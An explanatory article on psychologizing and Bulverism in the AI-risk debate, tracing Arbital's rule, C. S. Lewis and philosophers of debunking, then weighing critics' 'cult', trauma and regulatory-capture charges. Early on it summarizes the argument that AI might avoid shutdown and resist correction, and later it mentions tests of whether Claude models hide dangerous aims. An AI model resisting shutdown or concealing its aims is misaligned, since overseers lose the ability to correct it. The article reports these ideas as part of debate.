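# Psychologizing: explaining opponents' views on AI risk by their motives

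## What the Arbital page asks for and where it came from

Psychologizing means going past arguing that a view is wrong and speculating about what in people's minds made them believe it. This sense of the word comes from a short page on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend). The page's rule was that people writing on the site could speculate about the psychology of those they disagreed with only if they argued against the view first and labeled the speculation each time.

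Both sides of the debate over AI risk do a good deal of psychologizing. They disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Arbital hosted several of the worried side's main arguments, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (LessWrong team, 2025) summarizes each in about a line. One is that an agent with any level of intelligence can pursue any kind of goal, so intelligence alone does not guarantee good aims. Another is that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help with a very wide range of goals, so an AI might do both without anyone having asked it to. A third is that an agent that accepts correction from its developers is hard to build, because agents do not behave that way by default. Some doubters question whether AI systems will have goals of the relevant kind, and others expect engineers to find and fix the faults as they appear.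 These arguments are the object level of the dispute, meaning that they concern the machines rather than the people arguing.

### Who built Arbital

The idea for Arbital came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers who worry about AI risk. Alexei Andreev (2018), in *Arbital postmortem*, recalls hearing the pitch around the summer of 2014 and turning it down, having looked into earlier projects for mapping knowledge and found that many had failed. Andreev changed his mind in January 2015. Yudkowsky supplied the vision and the design, and Andreev wrote the code. They wanted to build a better Wikipedia, in which each page would explain one concept, and then a place for high-quality debate.

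The Arbital team mainly wanted to explain AI safety. But they feared that a site full of Yudkowsky's writing on AI would never win general acceptance, so in 2016 they turned to mathematics. Later they turned to debate, and built pages for individual claims where users could record a probability for each. Neither attracted enough writers. At the site's height, about a dozen people wrote regularly, and it had between 50 and 200 readers a day. Andreev spent 2017 working alone on a second version, then began closing the company and handing its software to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded.

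Andreev complained that almost everyone wanted better online discussions but almost nobody was willing to put in any work to get them. The rule about psychologizing depends on that willingness, because it asks writers to do more work for a duller page.

By early 2025 the old site barely functioned, and the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong worked with MIRI to move the site's public pages to LessWrong. According to *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, the same organization built both the current LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. That is probably why the page on psychologizing appears on both.

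### The rule, step by step

By Arbital's definition, people psychologize when they go past arguing that a position is in fact wrong and ask what could have gone wrong in the minds of those who believe it. The definition doesn't cover wondering why somebody holds a view that one shares or has no opinion about.

Arbital concedes that writers cannot realistically avoid psychologizing altogether, because cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment) are sometimes real and it can be important to understand how they apply. It objects to the effect on discussion, calling psychologizing potentially "pernicious and poisonous" and warning that it can degenerate very fast.

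Writers therefore had to tag or "greenlink" every place where they speculated about the psychology of people they thought were wrong. A greenlink was a link to another page on the site, and hovering over it brought up a summary of that page. In this case, Arbital's summary was a warning that it is sometimes important to consider how others might fall into error, but that psychoanalyzing them is dangerous. Readers could then see the warning at the sentence where the speculation began.

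The Arbital page's model wording is about UFOs. A writer who wants to explain what goes wrong in believers' minds should first link to a page arguing that there are no UFOs, and tell readers who don't know the arguments to read it before going on. The writer can then say that, given the stated belief that there are no UFOs, "I will now psychologize." Readers don't have to be persuaded by this point, but they must be able to inspect the case against UFOs, and the writer must make clear that the speculation depends on a premise they are free to reject. A reader who believes in UFOs can stop at the link and dispute the evidence, such as radar returns. The requirement is easy to meet in one respect, since a link to a bad argument would technically satisfy it.

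Labels like this make for clumsy prose. Arbital tells writers to treat it as an intended effect if the label makes a page less snappy, persuasive and fun to read, because psychologizing is fun and the labels are meant to keep it from taking over.

Arbital did forbid Bulverism. Yudkowsky defines it on the companion page, *Bulverism*, as explaining what goes so horribly wrong in the minds of people who believe something before explaining why the belief is wrong. He classes it as a kind of poisoning the well, the fallacy of turning an audience against someone in advance. The writer must first address the belief itself or send readers to a page that does.

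The difference is whether an argument comes first, so the same remark can be acceptable or not. For example, a writer might say that people believe in UFOs because they find an empty sky hard to bear. Arbital allowed this remark if it followed an argument and was labeled. If it follows an argument but has no label, the writer has broken the labeling rule. Without an argument, it is Bulverism even if labeled. The pages differ slightly on how much counts as Bulverism. The page on psychologizing describes it as "an extended discourse", while Yudkowsky's wording covers every mention of what goes wrong in believers' minds, so even a single unsupported aside would count.

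Neither page mentions AI, and their only example is UFOs. Both belong with the site's general norms of conduct, the kind that *Arbital practices*, by Eric B and Yudkowsky, collects under the question of how to engage with other people there without causing problems. Applying the rule to the dispute over AI risk therefore extends it. The extension is natural given what the site was for, but the rule's best-known advocate is also a party to the dispute, which is a good reason to hold his side to the rule as strictly as the other.

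### Ezekiel Bulver

The word "Bulverism" is about seventy years older than Arbital. C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, published a first version of his essay on Bulverism in the magazine *Time and Tide* in March 1941. According to *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis's shorter writings* (Smilde, 2008), he revised it under its present title as a paper for Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1944.

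Lewis had lost patience with followers of Freud and Marx who dismissed other people's beliefs as "tainted at the source", whether by a Freudian complex or by class interest. He asked them whether the taint affects all thoughts or only some, and whether it makes a thought untrue. If it affects all thoughts and makes them untrue, then Freudianism and Marxism are untrue too. If it doesn't make a thought untrue, it doesn't discredit their opponents' beliefs either. That leaves the ordinary view that only some thoughts are tainted, and somebody still has to find out which ones.

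Lewis argued that examining a thinker's wishes can't show whether a belief is false, because some of the things a person would like to be true are bound to be true. He imagines doing his accounts and concluding that he has a large balance at the bank. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to work through the sum. If his arithmetic is right, talk about his psychological condition is a waste of time. If it is wrong, psychology may help to explain how he came to be so bad at arithmetic, but only checking the sum can show the error.

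Ezekiel Bulver is the imaginary inventor of the opposite method. At the age of five, he hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver decides that he doesn't need to refute his opponents, and that he can achieve great success by assuming they are wrong and explaining why they made the mistake. The joke depends on the father being right. His claim is a theorem of Euclid's, and it holds for every triangle no matter who asserts it or why.

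Lewis acknowledged that either side could use this tactic. He had seen people dismiss Christianity by saying that comfortable parsons had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in another world. He could as easily reply that modern people have every reason to convince themselves that no eternal sanctions stand behind the morality they reject. Both motives may be real, but neither helps establish whether Christianity is true.

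The essay then argues that human reason must have a supernatural source, a claim Arbital's rule doesn't depend on. Lewis told his readers that once they had found the error, they could go on to its psychological causes if they liked. Arbital's rule follows the same order and adds the label.

### "A final caution"

Yudkowsky had taken much the same position about ten years before the Arbital pages, in a chapter that covered AI among other risks. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) is a draft of that chapter, written for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Most of it surveys psychological research for people who estimate such risks, and it lists reasons why others might ignore those risks. Near the end, under the heading "A final caution", Yudkowsky discusses how people can misuse this knowledge.

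He warns that any true idea that makes a person uncomfortable will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error. The list of known biases is long enough for that. If some bias fits nearly every unwelcome idea, true or false, then finding one that fits barely changes the odds that the idea is true.

Yudkowsky argues that someone who thinks an opponent has made a psychological error should first show competence by refuting the factual errors it led to. "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" he asks. He worries that knowing a little psychology tempts people to meddle in arguments where they have no technical expertise, by analyzing the disputants.

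He illustrates this with a novel about an asteroid that destroys modern civilization. A critic might call the book extreme, dystopian and apocalyptic, a symptom of its author's inability to cope with a complex technological society. That may be fair comment on a novel, but literary criticism doesn't help estimate the annual probability of an asteroid strike, which requires studying astronomy and the historical record.

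The journalist Joel Garreau published a book about technological change in 2005. He seemed to Yudkowsky to find a scenario in which a mind gains capability slowly more mature and sophisticated than one in which its intelligence rises rapidly. Yudkowsky replied that the speed of such a rise is a technical question and that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve." This reply already uses the word that heads the Arbital page. Yudkowsky had a stake in the exchange because he took the rapid scenario seriously, but his reply doesn't support that scenario either, since calling believers in gradual progress complacent wouldn't show how fast the rise would be.

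He did think the vocabulary of heuristics and biases was harder to abuse than the vocabulary of psychoanalysis, because of what the accuser has to do next. His example is the conjunction fallacy, which is rating a detailed story as more probable than a simpler one it contains. This is a mistake because P(A and B) can never be greater than P(A). Professional forecasters still make it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the same suspension would happen and Russia would invade Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities.

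To accuse a forecaster of this fallacy, one has to list the details that make the forecast less likely, and those details are about the world. Suppose a forecast needs seven independent things to happen, each with a probability of 90 percent. The probability of all seven is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent. The forecaster can answer that one of the seven isn't needed, or that they tend to occur together, and the two are then arguing about the forecast itself. Accusing the forecaster of secretly longing for the end of the world doesn't lead back to the forecast in this way.

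This protection is uneven. The chapter also covers motivated cognition, the effortful search for reasons to believe what one wants to believe, and accusing someone of it is a claim about what they want. It is also easy to look for a bias, even one with a technical name, only in other people. Yudkowsky thought that people who do this end up worse off for having learned about biases, because each new one gives them another way to resist evidence. He avoided discussing the research on overconfidence unless he had already covered confirmation bias, so that he could give this warning.

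### Four questions for any charge

The rule, with Lewis's essay and the chapter behind it, can be read as four questions to ask anyone who explains a view on AI by the motives of the people who hold it. Neither Arbital nor the chapter presents it as a checklist.

1. Did the accuser argue against the view first? A link to somebody else's argument counts, as it does in the UFO example.
2. Does the accuser label the speculation? Readers should be able to see where the case against the view stops and the guesswork about its holders begins.
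3. Is there evidence for the motive? Arbital makes room for psychologizing because some biases are real, and a story about someone's fears or salary can fit very well without being true. This asks for more than the page does, since Arbital requires a label on speculation and no proof of it.
4. Which conclusion does the motive bear on? Lewis's suspicious friend may have good reason to check his accounts with special care, and still cannot read the balance off his wishes. Treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, but a motive may still affect how far to trust someone's unsupported word.

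## What a person's motives can and cannot show about their view

A charge about motives usually comes as a single remark, such as "you only believe that because it suits you." Spelled out, the reasoning behind it runs like this:

1. She has a motive to believe X.
2. That motive, and not the reasons she gives, produced her belief.
3. So X is false.

Showing that she has a motive doesn't show that it produced her belief. Even if it did, X could still be true.

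### Did the motive produce the belief?

A motive is at least some evidence of bias. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip (2023) imagines a billionaire who sincerely believes that taxing income is theft and has sophisticated arguments for this view. Worsnip also imagines a Supreme Court justice who claims to follow only the plain original meaning of statutes, yet whose readings reliably match her politics.

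People usually can't believe something just by wanting to, but a wish can bias how they look into a question, often without their noticing. Connor would gain from lower taxes whether or not taxation is theft, but he is more comfortable thinking that he has justice on his side. When a belief fits someone's interests this neatly, Worsnip thinks we should take seriously the possibility that the interests helped produce it, but the fit alone can't show that they did.

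Comparing cases gives better evidence. Flowerree, in *When to Psychologize?*, describes an employer, Jim, who rejects one candidate, Kimi, because she is aggressive and loud, and then favors another, Chad, for the same traits. Jim may be sincere about his reason for rejecting Kimi, but something else must explain the difference, presumably a view about women that he would deny holding. Smyth (2021), in *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, gives the example of a judge who sentences black defendants to 50 percent more jail time than others for the same crimes. Unless something else explains the gap, the record is good evidence of racist attitudes, whatever reasons the judge gives.

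Most accusers lack this kind of evidence. Smyth considers people who watch a video of angry students demanding that a university fire a professor and call the students "snowflakes". The video shows that the students are angry and think the professor should go, and viewers can reasonably infer that the anger is a main cause of their opinion. But the insult implies that the students would get angry at almost anything, and the accusers would need to know how they have behaved on other occasions to show that. People also sometimes get angry because they have noticed a real injustice.

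Someone who already thinks the professor did nothing wrong will find it obvious that the students are oversensitive, because any reaction would then be an overreaction. But this diagnosis depends on the professor's innocence, so it would be better to argue for that directly.

Sometimes the accuser correctly identifies what caused a belief, but that cause also led the believer to good reasons for it. Flowerree imagines telling a philosopher, Mary, that going to Harvard is the only thing that made her reject the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Mary can reply that she came across the arguments against the distinction at Harvard.

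### Does a bad cause make the belief false?

In 1934 the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel complained that people were using the fact that a man was rich or poor, married or single, to disprove whatever he said. They blamed popular psychoanalysis and wrote that critics could "refute" any argument by "inventing some unfavorable psychogenetic account" of how its proponent came to hold it. According to Smyth, the phrase "genetic fallacy" first appeared in their textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*.

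Smyth thinks Cohen and Nagel misunderstood their target. A debunking explanation is an account of a belief's causes meant to show that the believer lacks good grounds for it, but it leaves open whether the belief is true. Freud, who famously explained religious belief this way, insisted that a belief could be both an illusion and true.

In Smyth's example, a man advises a colleague to seem mild and unambitious around her superiors. Someone overhears and says he is only afraid she'll get the jobs he wants. If that's right, meekness may still be the way to get ahead at that company, but she no longer has a reason to believe it just because he said so.

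This account describes Freud fairly but is generous to debunkers in general. Some people still treat a motive as a disproof, as did those Cohen and Nagel were complaining about.

Some philosophers hold that learning you are probably biased about something needn't, by itself, change how confident you are of it, but Worsnip thinks it usually should. Becoming less confident of a belief is still far from concluding that it is false. Someone deciding whether to trust another person's word can use simple arithmetic to work out how far their confidence should fall.

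### Taking someone's word and checking their argument

Suppose the residents of a town think there is a 10 percent chance that their dam is dangerous. They ask an engineer who has nothing to gain either way. She would warn them with probability 80 percent if the dam were dangerous, and 10 percent if it were safe. She warns them. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance of danger is now

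(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17, or about 47 percent.

Now suppose that her firm would win the contract for repairs. She would warn them with probability 90 percent if the dam were dangerous, and 70 percent if it were safe. After her warning, the chance of danger is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.72, or 12.5 percent.

The warning is now weak evidence, because she would probably have given it even if the dam were safe. Residents who took her for a neutral expert and later found out about the contract should lower their estimate from 47 percent to 12.5 percent. But they have no reason to go below the 10 percent they started with. Even a warning from an engineer who condemned every dam she saw would leave them at 10 percent. Her warning could justify a lower estimate only if she were more likely to warn about a safe dam than a dangerous one, and wanting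 a repair contract doesn't make that true.

A motive can also make a warning more credible. If the engineer would lose her job for speaking up, there might be a 50 percent chance that she warns the town when the dam is dangerous and only a 2 percent chance when it is safe. Given her warning, the probability that the dam is dangerous would then rise to about 74 percent.

All these figures assume that the residents have only her word to go on. Her motives matter only to the extent that they rely on her. If she shows them water seeping through the foundations, and they can measure it themselves, the seepage is as good a sign of danger as it would be if a rival firm had pointed it out.

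The residents may be relying on her more than they realize, because she chose which readings to show them. Perhaps the dam has forty gauges and she reported only the three with alarming readings. All three readings are correct, but a safe dam might well produce three such readings out of forty. The contract gives the residents a good reason to ask about the other thirty-seven gauges, but it doesn't show what those gauges read.

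When a keen advocate finds only weak arguments, her claim can become less likely to be true. Suppose an engineer badly wants the contract and searches for months. She would find strong evidence of danger 80 percent of the time if the dam were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it were safe, but she finds only a few hairline cracks. The residents' estimate of the chance of danger should then fall from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent. Her eagerness matters because it makes her unlikely to have missed strong evidence or withheld it. But the residents have to examine her case to learn that the cracks are weak evidence.

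### How people respond to a conflict of interest

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence. The researchers gave 439 American college students 24 scientific claims, half of which were there only to disguise the purpose of the study. Of the other twelve, six appeared alone and six came with an attack. The claims described invented or obscure phenomena, so that nobody would have firm opinions about them.

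One claim, attributed to a Dr. Martinez, was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version of the questionnaire, students might also read that his study had no control group, or that he had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. Other versions contained accusations that he had fabricated data, in this study or an earlier one, or criticism of his competence. The students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose). They were told to judge the truth of the claim and set aside their feelings about the researcher. Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States.

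The table gives the average change in people's ratings compared with the same claim on its own. A negative number means they found the claim less convincing.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Degree from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
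| Reputation for sloppy research | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Barnes and colleagues found no significant difference in either group between the damage done by a flaw in a study and the damage done by a conflict of interest, though they had expected the flaw to do more. Attacks on competence had no significant effect.

These people weren't necessarily committing the genetic fallacy. They had little to go on except Dr. Martinez's word, and the dam example suggests that they were right to discount it once they knew who was paying him. Nobody rated the claims before hearing that a scientist had made them, so the experiment can't show whether the conflict of interest made anyone believe the claims less than they did initially. Their indifference to sloppiness is harder to defend, since a careless researcher's word is also less reliable.

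Also, the conflict of interest consisted of payments, which somebody could look up. Accusing an opponent of a hidden wish is more speculative, and the experiment didn't test how well that works. Still, the results suggest that attacking motives can do as much damage as pointing out a real flaw in the research, and it usually takes much less work. Barnes and colleagues cite a survey that found allegations of widespread conflicts of interest in biomedicine on 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites.

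### When is it permissible to psychologize?

Smyth argues that there is a moral presumption against debunking particular people, because it normally humiliates them. The accuser can overcome this presumption only by meeting four conditions. The accuser must be reasonably sure what caused the belief and that the cause is bad. They must have a purpose important enough to justify the humiliation, such as helping the person to change or warning others about them. Debunking must be an effective way to achieve that purpose, and the good it does must outweigh any unintended harm.

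Smyth doubts that many accusers meet all four conditions. People accused of bias in public tend to get defensive, so a tactful suggestion from a friend is more likely to change them. Warning others depends on their trust in the accuser, and Smyth thinks habitual debunking destroys trust between groups. In a divided society, even a true accusation may persuade only people who already believed something like it.

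Flowerree discusses dismissive psychologizing, which means setting aside someone's stated reasons because they are supposedly not her real ones. If the accuser is mistaken, this wrongs the other person, because nobody considers her reasons. Flowerree thinks it can wrong her even when the accuser never voices the suspicion, much as nodding politely at an expert while ignoring everything he said would be insulting. Flowerree concludes that we may psychologize a sincere person only when we are in a position to know that she is in bad faith. Bad faith, which here includes honest self-deception, means that the reason she gives isn't what moves her and that she would reject an accurate account of what does.

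Two of Flowerree's cases show what "in a position to know" requires. In HUNGRY, your partner insists on a restaurant an hour away and gets more and more upset. You know from long experience that she has trouble with low blood sugar and doesn't notice it, so you ignore her arguments and offer her a granola bar. In HORMONAL, Sarah tells her employee Brad that his work is poor, and he decides she is just being hormonal and emotional.

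Flowerree thinks you treat your partner acceptably when you attribute their irritability to low blood sugar, but Brad wrongs Sarah when he attributes hers to hormones. Low blood sugar and hormones can both make a person irritable. The difference is that you have often been right about your partner, while Brad relies on a stock explanation that has long been used to wrongly silence women. That explanation would be an unreliable guide even if it were occasionally correct.

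The rule is awkward to apply because anyone who knows that a person is self-deceived has already made the judgment the rule is supposed to govern. In practice, Flowerree's advice is to wait until you have enough evidence to know. In the meantime, you may treat self-deception as a hypothesis, as a therapist does with a patient who has asked for help. Outside therapy, even a question can do harm. If Brad asks Sarah whether she is sure this isn't hormones, she has to prove that it isn't.

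One objection is that self-deception is so common in some groups that we should presume it in all their members. Flowerree discusses a version about people from socially dominant groups, who may have motives for staying ignorant of racism. Suppose an old friend from such a group supports a politician you despise. She says she likes his economic policies, but you suspect her real reason is xenophobia.

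Flowerree grants, for the sake of argument, that most people in your friend's position are culpably ignorant. Your friend might be deceiving herself, or she might sincerely see no threat to civil rights because the sources she trusts never mention one. You can't tell which at the start of the conversation, and Flowerree calls it bad reasoning to conclude that a particular member of a group is culpably ignorant because many members are.

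That is too strong as a point about probability, since a trait that is common in a group is more likely in any member you know nothing else about. It works better as a point about how much evidence an accusation needs. If your friend is only misinformed, dismissing her reasons is unfair to her and leaves her misinformed. Answering them might correct her, and her response may help you find out whether she was deceiving herself.

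Robin Hanson, an economist who has written a book about hidden motives, thinks Smyth's argument undermines itself. In *The Debunking of Debunking*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that Smyth explains debunking by the debunkers' own hidden motives. Smyth does say that debunkers enjoy it and often just want to score points. But Hanson's objection doesn't apply to Smyth's complaint that debunkers lack evidence, because that complaint doesn't depend on their motives.

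Smyth had exempted general debunking arguments, which are aimed at philosophical positions rather than particular people. Hanson replies that a general argument can humiliate a large group. This is a good objection, and Smyth himself blames attacks on whole political groups for much of the damage that debunking does. Hanson accepts that exposing motives starts fights and loses friends. But he thinks hidden motives are common and relevant to many debates, so anyone who always told an audience the most relevant truth would probably have to humiliate many people.

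Shields (2026), in *Psychologizing, Authority, and Propaganda*, argues that we should psychologize people in powerful formal positions by default and be more hesitant with everyone else. Treating ordinary citizens as incapable of reasoning can encourage others to deny them an equal part in political life. Powerful officials are in much less danger of losing their say, which is one reason to treat them differently. But the default doesn't replace evidence about a particular official, and some officials will have meant what they said.

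Worsnip's *In Defense of Psychologizing* (2026) denies that the practice is necessarily uncivil or disrespectful, and argues that it is often our only practical way to criticize a view, because rebutting people's stated reasons has limited effect. For example, if the billionaire Connor's wishes are guiding his reading, refuting one of his arguments may just lead him to find another. Listeners who can't follow the arguments also have to decide whom to trust. Connor's motives are relevant only to how far those listeners should take his word, and he could still be right about taxation.

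These philosophers disagree about when we may set aside a person's stated reasons, whereas Arbital's rule only requires a writer to refute a view before psychologizing about its supporters, and to label the psychologizing. A writer who did both could still accuse the supporters of self-deception without any evidence, which would break Flowerree's rule. But Flowerree's rule would let someone who knew that an opponent was in bad faith go straight to the opponent's real motives, which Arbital forbade as Bulverism.

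Arbital's rule required a label even on kindly explanations of why someone holds a view. Flowerree, for example, describes coping with a racist grandparent by remembering that the grandparent grew up where such attitudes were everywhere. Flowerree calls this empathetic imagination and thinks it can make people more patient with each other.

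## The "doomsday cult" charge against people who warn of AI catastrophe

Critics have explained the warnings about AI in at least three ways. They say the people giving them have joined something like a religion, are projecting private fears onto the world, or stand to gain money or influence. One critic may make all three charges, but each needs its own evidence, and evidence for one can count against another. For example, greed doesn't explain well why someone would give up a job at an AI company to issue a warning, but faith easily would.

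### Religion 2.0

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a well-known version of the religious explanation in a talk at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016. In the talk, published on the site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), he responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. Bostrom argued that a machine might rapidly improve itself until it far surpassed humans, and then destroy them in pursuit of its own goals.

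Cegłowski calls belief in this scenario "a form of religion". He argues that people who imagine building something "functionally identical with God" can be committed atheists and still enjoy the comforts of faith. In his account, they believe the AI will be all-powerful and either benevolent or the Devil, they feel that they must act now, and they need money. He also counts four ways in which superintelligence is supposed to offer immortality, one of which depends on backups of our simulated universe.

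His best argument is that if you are easily persuaded, finding a case persuasive is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose people in robes come to your door and, after an hour, persuade you that a UFO is on its way. You can't fault their arguments, but Cegłowski thinks you should give more weight to the fact that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who found as a young man that every crank history he read convinced him, although the histories contradicted each other.

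That is a good reason to distrust one's own reaction to a clever argument, but it applies equally to clever arguments that AI is safe. Judging by appearances can also go wrong. Cegłowski opens with the Los Alamos physicists who worried that the first atomic bomb test would set the atmosphere on fire, and who settled the question with a calculation. They were brilliant people in a remote compound discussing the end of the world, yet he calls their concern legitimate.

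Cegłowski mostly keeps to Arbital's order. Before making his case, he wonders whether very smart people are vulnerable to "religious conversion about AI risk". But he then says he will engage the substance, gives eleven arguments, and puts most of his remarks about believers under a separate heading, "The Outside Argument".

The eleven arguments vary in quality. One is that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine able to discuss Shakespeare wouldn't devote itself to making paper clips. Another is that AI had advanced by training simple networks on large amounts of data, and these networks have no obvious part that a machine could keep improving. A third is that people who can't build a secure webcam won't manage to program reliable values into a superintelligence, but that seems more like a reason to worry about AI.

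He also called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That is out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) spends dozens of pages on whether the company's Claude models could be hiding dangerous abilities or aims, and draws on tests of those models.

A critic on LessWrong called one line of the talk "classic Bulverism". Cegłowski had said that a computer taking over the world is a stock science fiction idea, but that enough people believed in it to make it worth discussing. The critic took this as dismissing an idea because of its source. That charge would be unfair to the talk as a whole, which gave eleven arguments. The critic's better complaint was that Cegłowski ignored the existing replies to those arguments, and would have spoken differently if Bostrom had been in the audience with an hour to prepare an answer. Arbital's rule doesn't cover this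 complaint, because it requires critics to give an argument but doesn't require the argument to be good.

The comparison with religion was still circulating in June 2026, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk to new readers.

### An apocalypse cult

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge more bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He divides people who want AI regulated into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", named after the sincere campaigners for Prohibition and the smugglers who profited from it. He then concedes that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and turns to the arguments.

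His main argument is that fear of a murderous AI is "a profound category error". He says AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that it has no goals and can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive and didn't evolve by fighting for survival. He adds that believers offer no testable hypothesis. He turns to motives only after these arguments, saying he will do "something I would normally not do and question their motives as well", which is very close to the label Arbital asked for.

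He had already questioned them early in the essay, breaking the rule he follows later. Before making any argument about AI, he describes the public debate as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia" and says that anyone paid to foster panic is probably a Bootlegger.

The category-error argument depends on whether something must be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program isn't alive, yet it reliably chooses moves that lead to winning, and the worry about AI concerns behavior of that kind. Still, the argument is about machines, so readers can assess it without knowing anything about the people who disagree.

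Andreessen offers less support for the cult charge itself. He mentions California's many cults and the movement's rich donors, who had included the disgraced cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. He also quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society that will change everything, and inserts AI terms in brackets. Part of that definition fits Andreessen too, since he thinks AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created and considers developing it a moral obligation.

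He concludes that a cult's extreme beliefs shouldn't determine the law. But if the beliefs were true, lawmakers would need to act on them, so this conclusion also depends on the category-error argument.

Andreessen has a financial interest too, since a technology investor can lose money if Washington regulates technology. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. His financial interest doesn't refute his argument, just as receiving a grant doesn't refute a safety researcher's argument.

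### Fear from childhood

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, offered a more sympathetic explanation from inside the LessWrong community. In his hypothetical, many very smart people went through something painful as infants, before they had words or even a concept of other people. They couldn't remember it as an event, so it would affect how they saw the whole world, and they might express it by calling the world horrifying. When friends agreed that things were terrifying, they would feel heard but not comforted, so they would have to "cry louder". A group of such people would find the outlook steadily worse no matter what happened in AI.

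Valentine added many caveats to this, granting that there is "a real concern" about AI, admitting that the trauma story may be entirely wrong, and asking readers only to stop and reconsider if the situation at the start of 2028 feels much as it did in mid-2025.

One commenter found the trauma explanation "too much like Bulverism for my taste." Valentine replied that the aim was to agree in advance on signs that would show whether the explanation was right. Valentine later reduced the position to two claims, neither of which implies that AI is safe: bad psychological influences seem to be at work, and such influences make it harder to tell what is real.

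This is a good answer on whether the danger exists. But Valentine also guessed that the doom was "exaggerated but not fabricated", and said this guess didn't come from going through the arguments and finding refutations. Calling an estimate exaggerated means saying it is wrong. Valentine had explained this error before showing that there was one, so the commenter was right on that point.

Some readers suggested ways to get evidence. One pointed out that predicting when advanced AI will arrive is more gripping than it is useful for planning, whereas interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, is useful but has little emotional pull. A community driven by fear would therefore tend to spend too much time on dates and too little on interpretability. This reader thought the community included both people driven by fear and people who were not, and guessed that the fearful were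 the majority, but gave no figures. Another reader proposed measuring people's moods before and after they became convinced of the danger. The results would be hard to interpret, because learning about a real danger also makes people feel worse.

The 2028 deadline was also a weak test. Commenters pointed out that many people with short forecasts expected the crucial period to come in the 2030s, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. Valentine accepted this. Another commenter observed that even if terror had distorted the community's reasoning, that would leave everyone uncertain about AI without ruling out disaster.

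### Marketing and regulation

When a company warns that its product might overpower humanity, it is also advertising how powerful the product is. It may gain further if the warnings lead to rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Using regulation for private advantage in this way is called regulatory capture.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew this accusation in October 2025 after publishing a speech in *Import AI 431* that called for "appropriate fear" of AI (Clark, 2025). He pointed to signs that AI systems were aware of their situation. He took these as a symptom of something complex inside the systems that nobody could fully explain or predict. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was running a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. Sacks's post is a plain case of Bulverism because he didn't discuss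 in it whether Clark was right about the systems.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of trying to escape regulation. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, the kind of access that employees have. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that the proposal was suspicious enough to look like "an attempt to evade oversight", because METR had only about 35 employees and Anthropic could remove them at any time. Gyges at least gives reasons for thinking the proposal inadequate before speculating at length about how anyone came to make it.

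The two accusations would fit together if Anthropic wanted a mild national law in place of stricter state laws. Some evidence about this comes from a leaked bill that the company had drafted, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A draft bill is better evidence of a motive than a resemblance to religion, because anyone can compare its clauses with the laws it would replace. But a company can want a convenient law and also believe that its technology is dangerous.

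Andreessen advised readers to watch what AI developers do and ignore what they say. Anthropic looks bad by that test. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The calls may be insincere, but the pace of work would also make sense if Amodei believes that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to somebody less careful.

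Commercial motives can also favor reassurance. Anthropic has to persuade customers and governments that its current models are safe to use, and its *Risk Report* argues that the expected harm from them is low. So a reader who distrusts the company has reason to doubt both its warnings and its reassurances.

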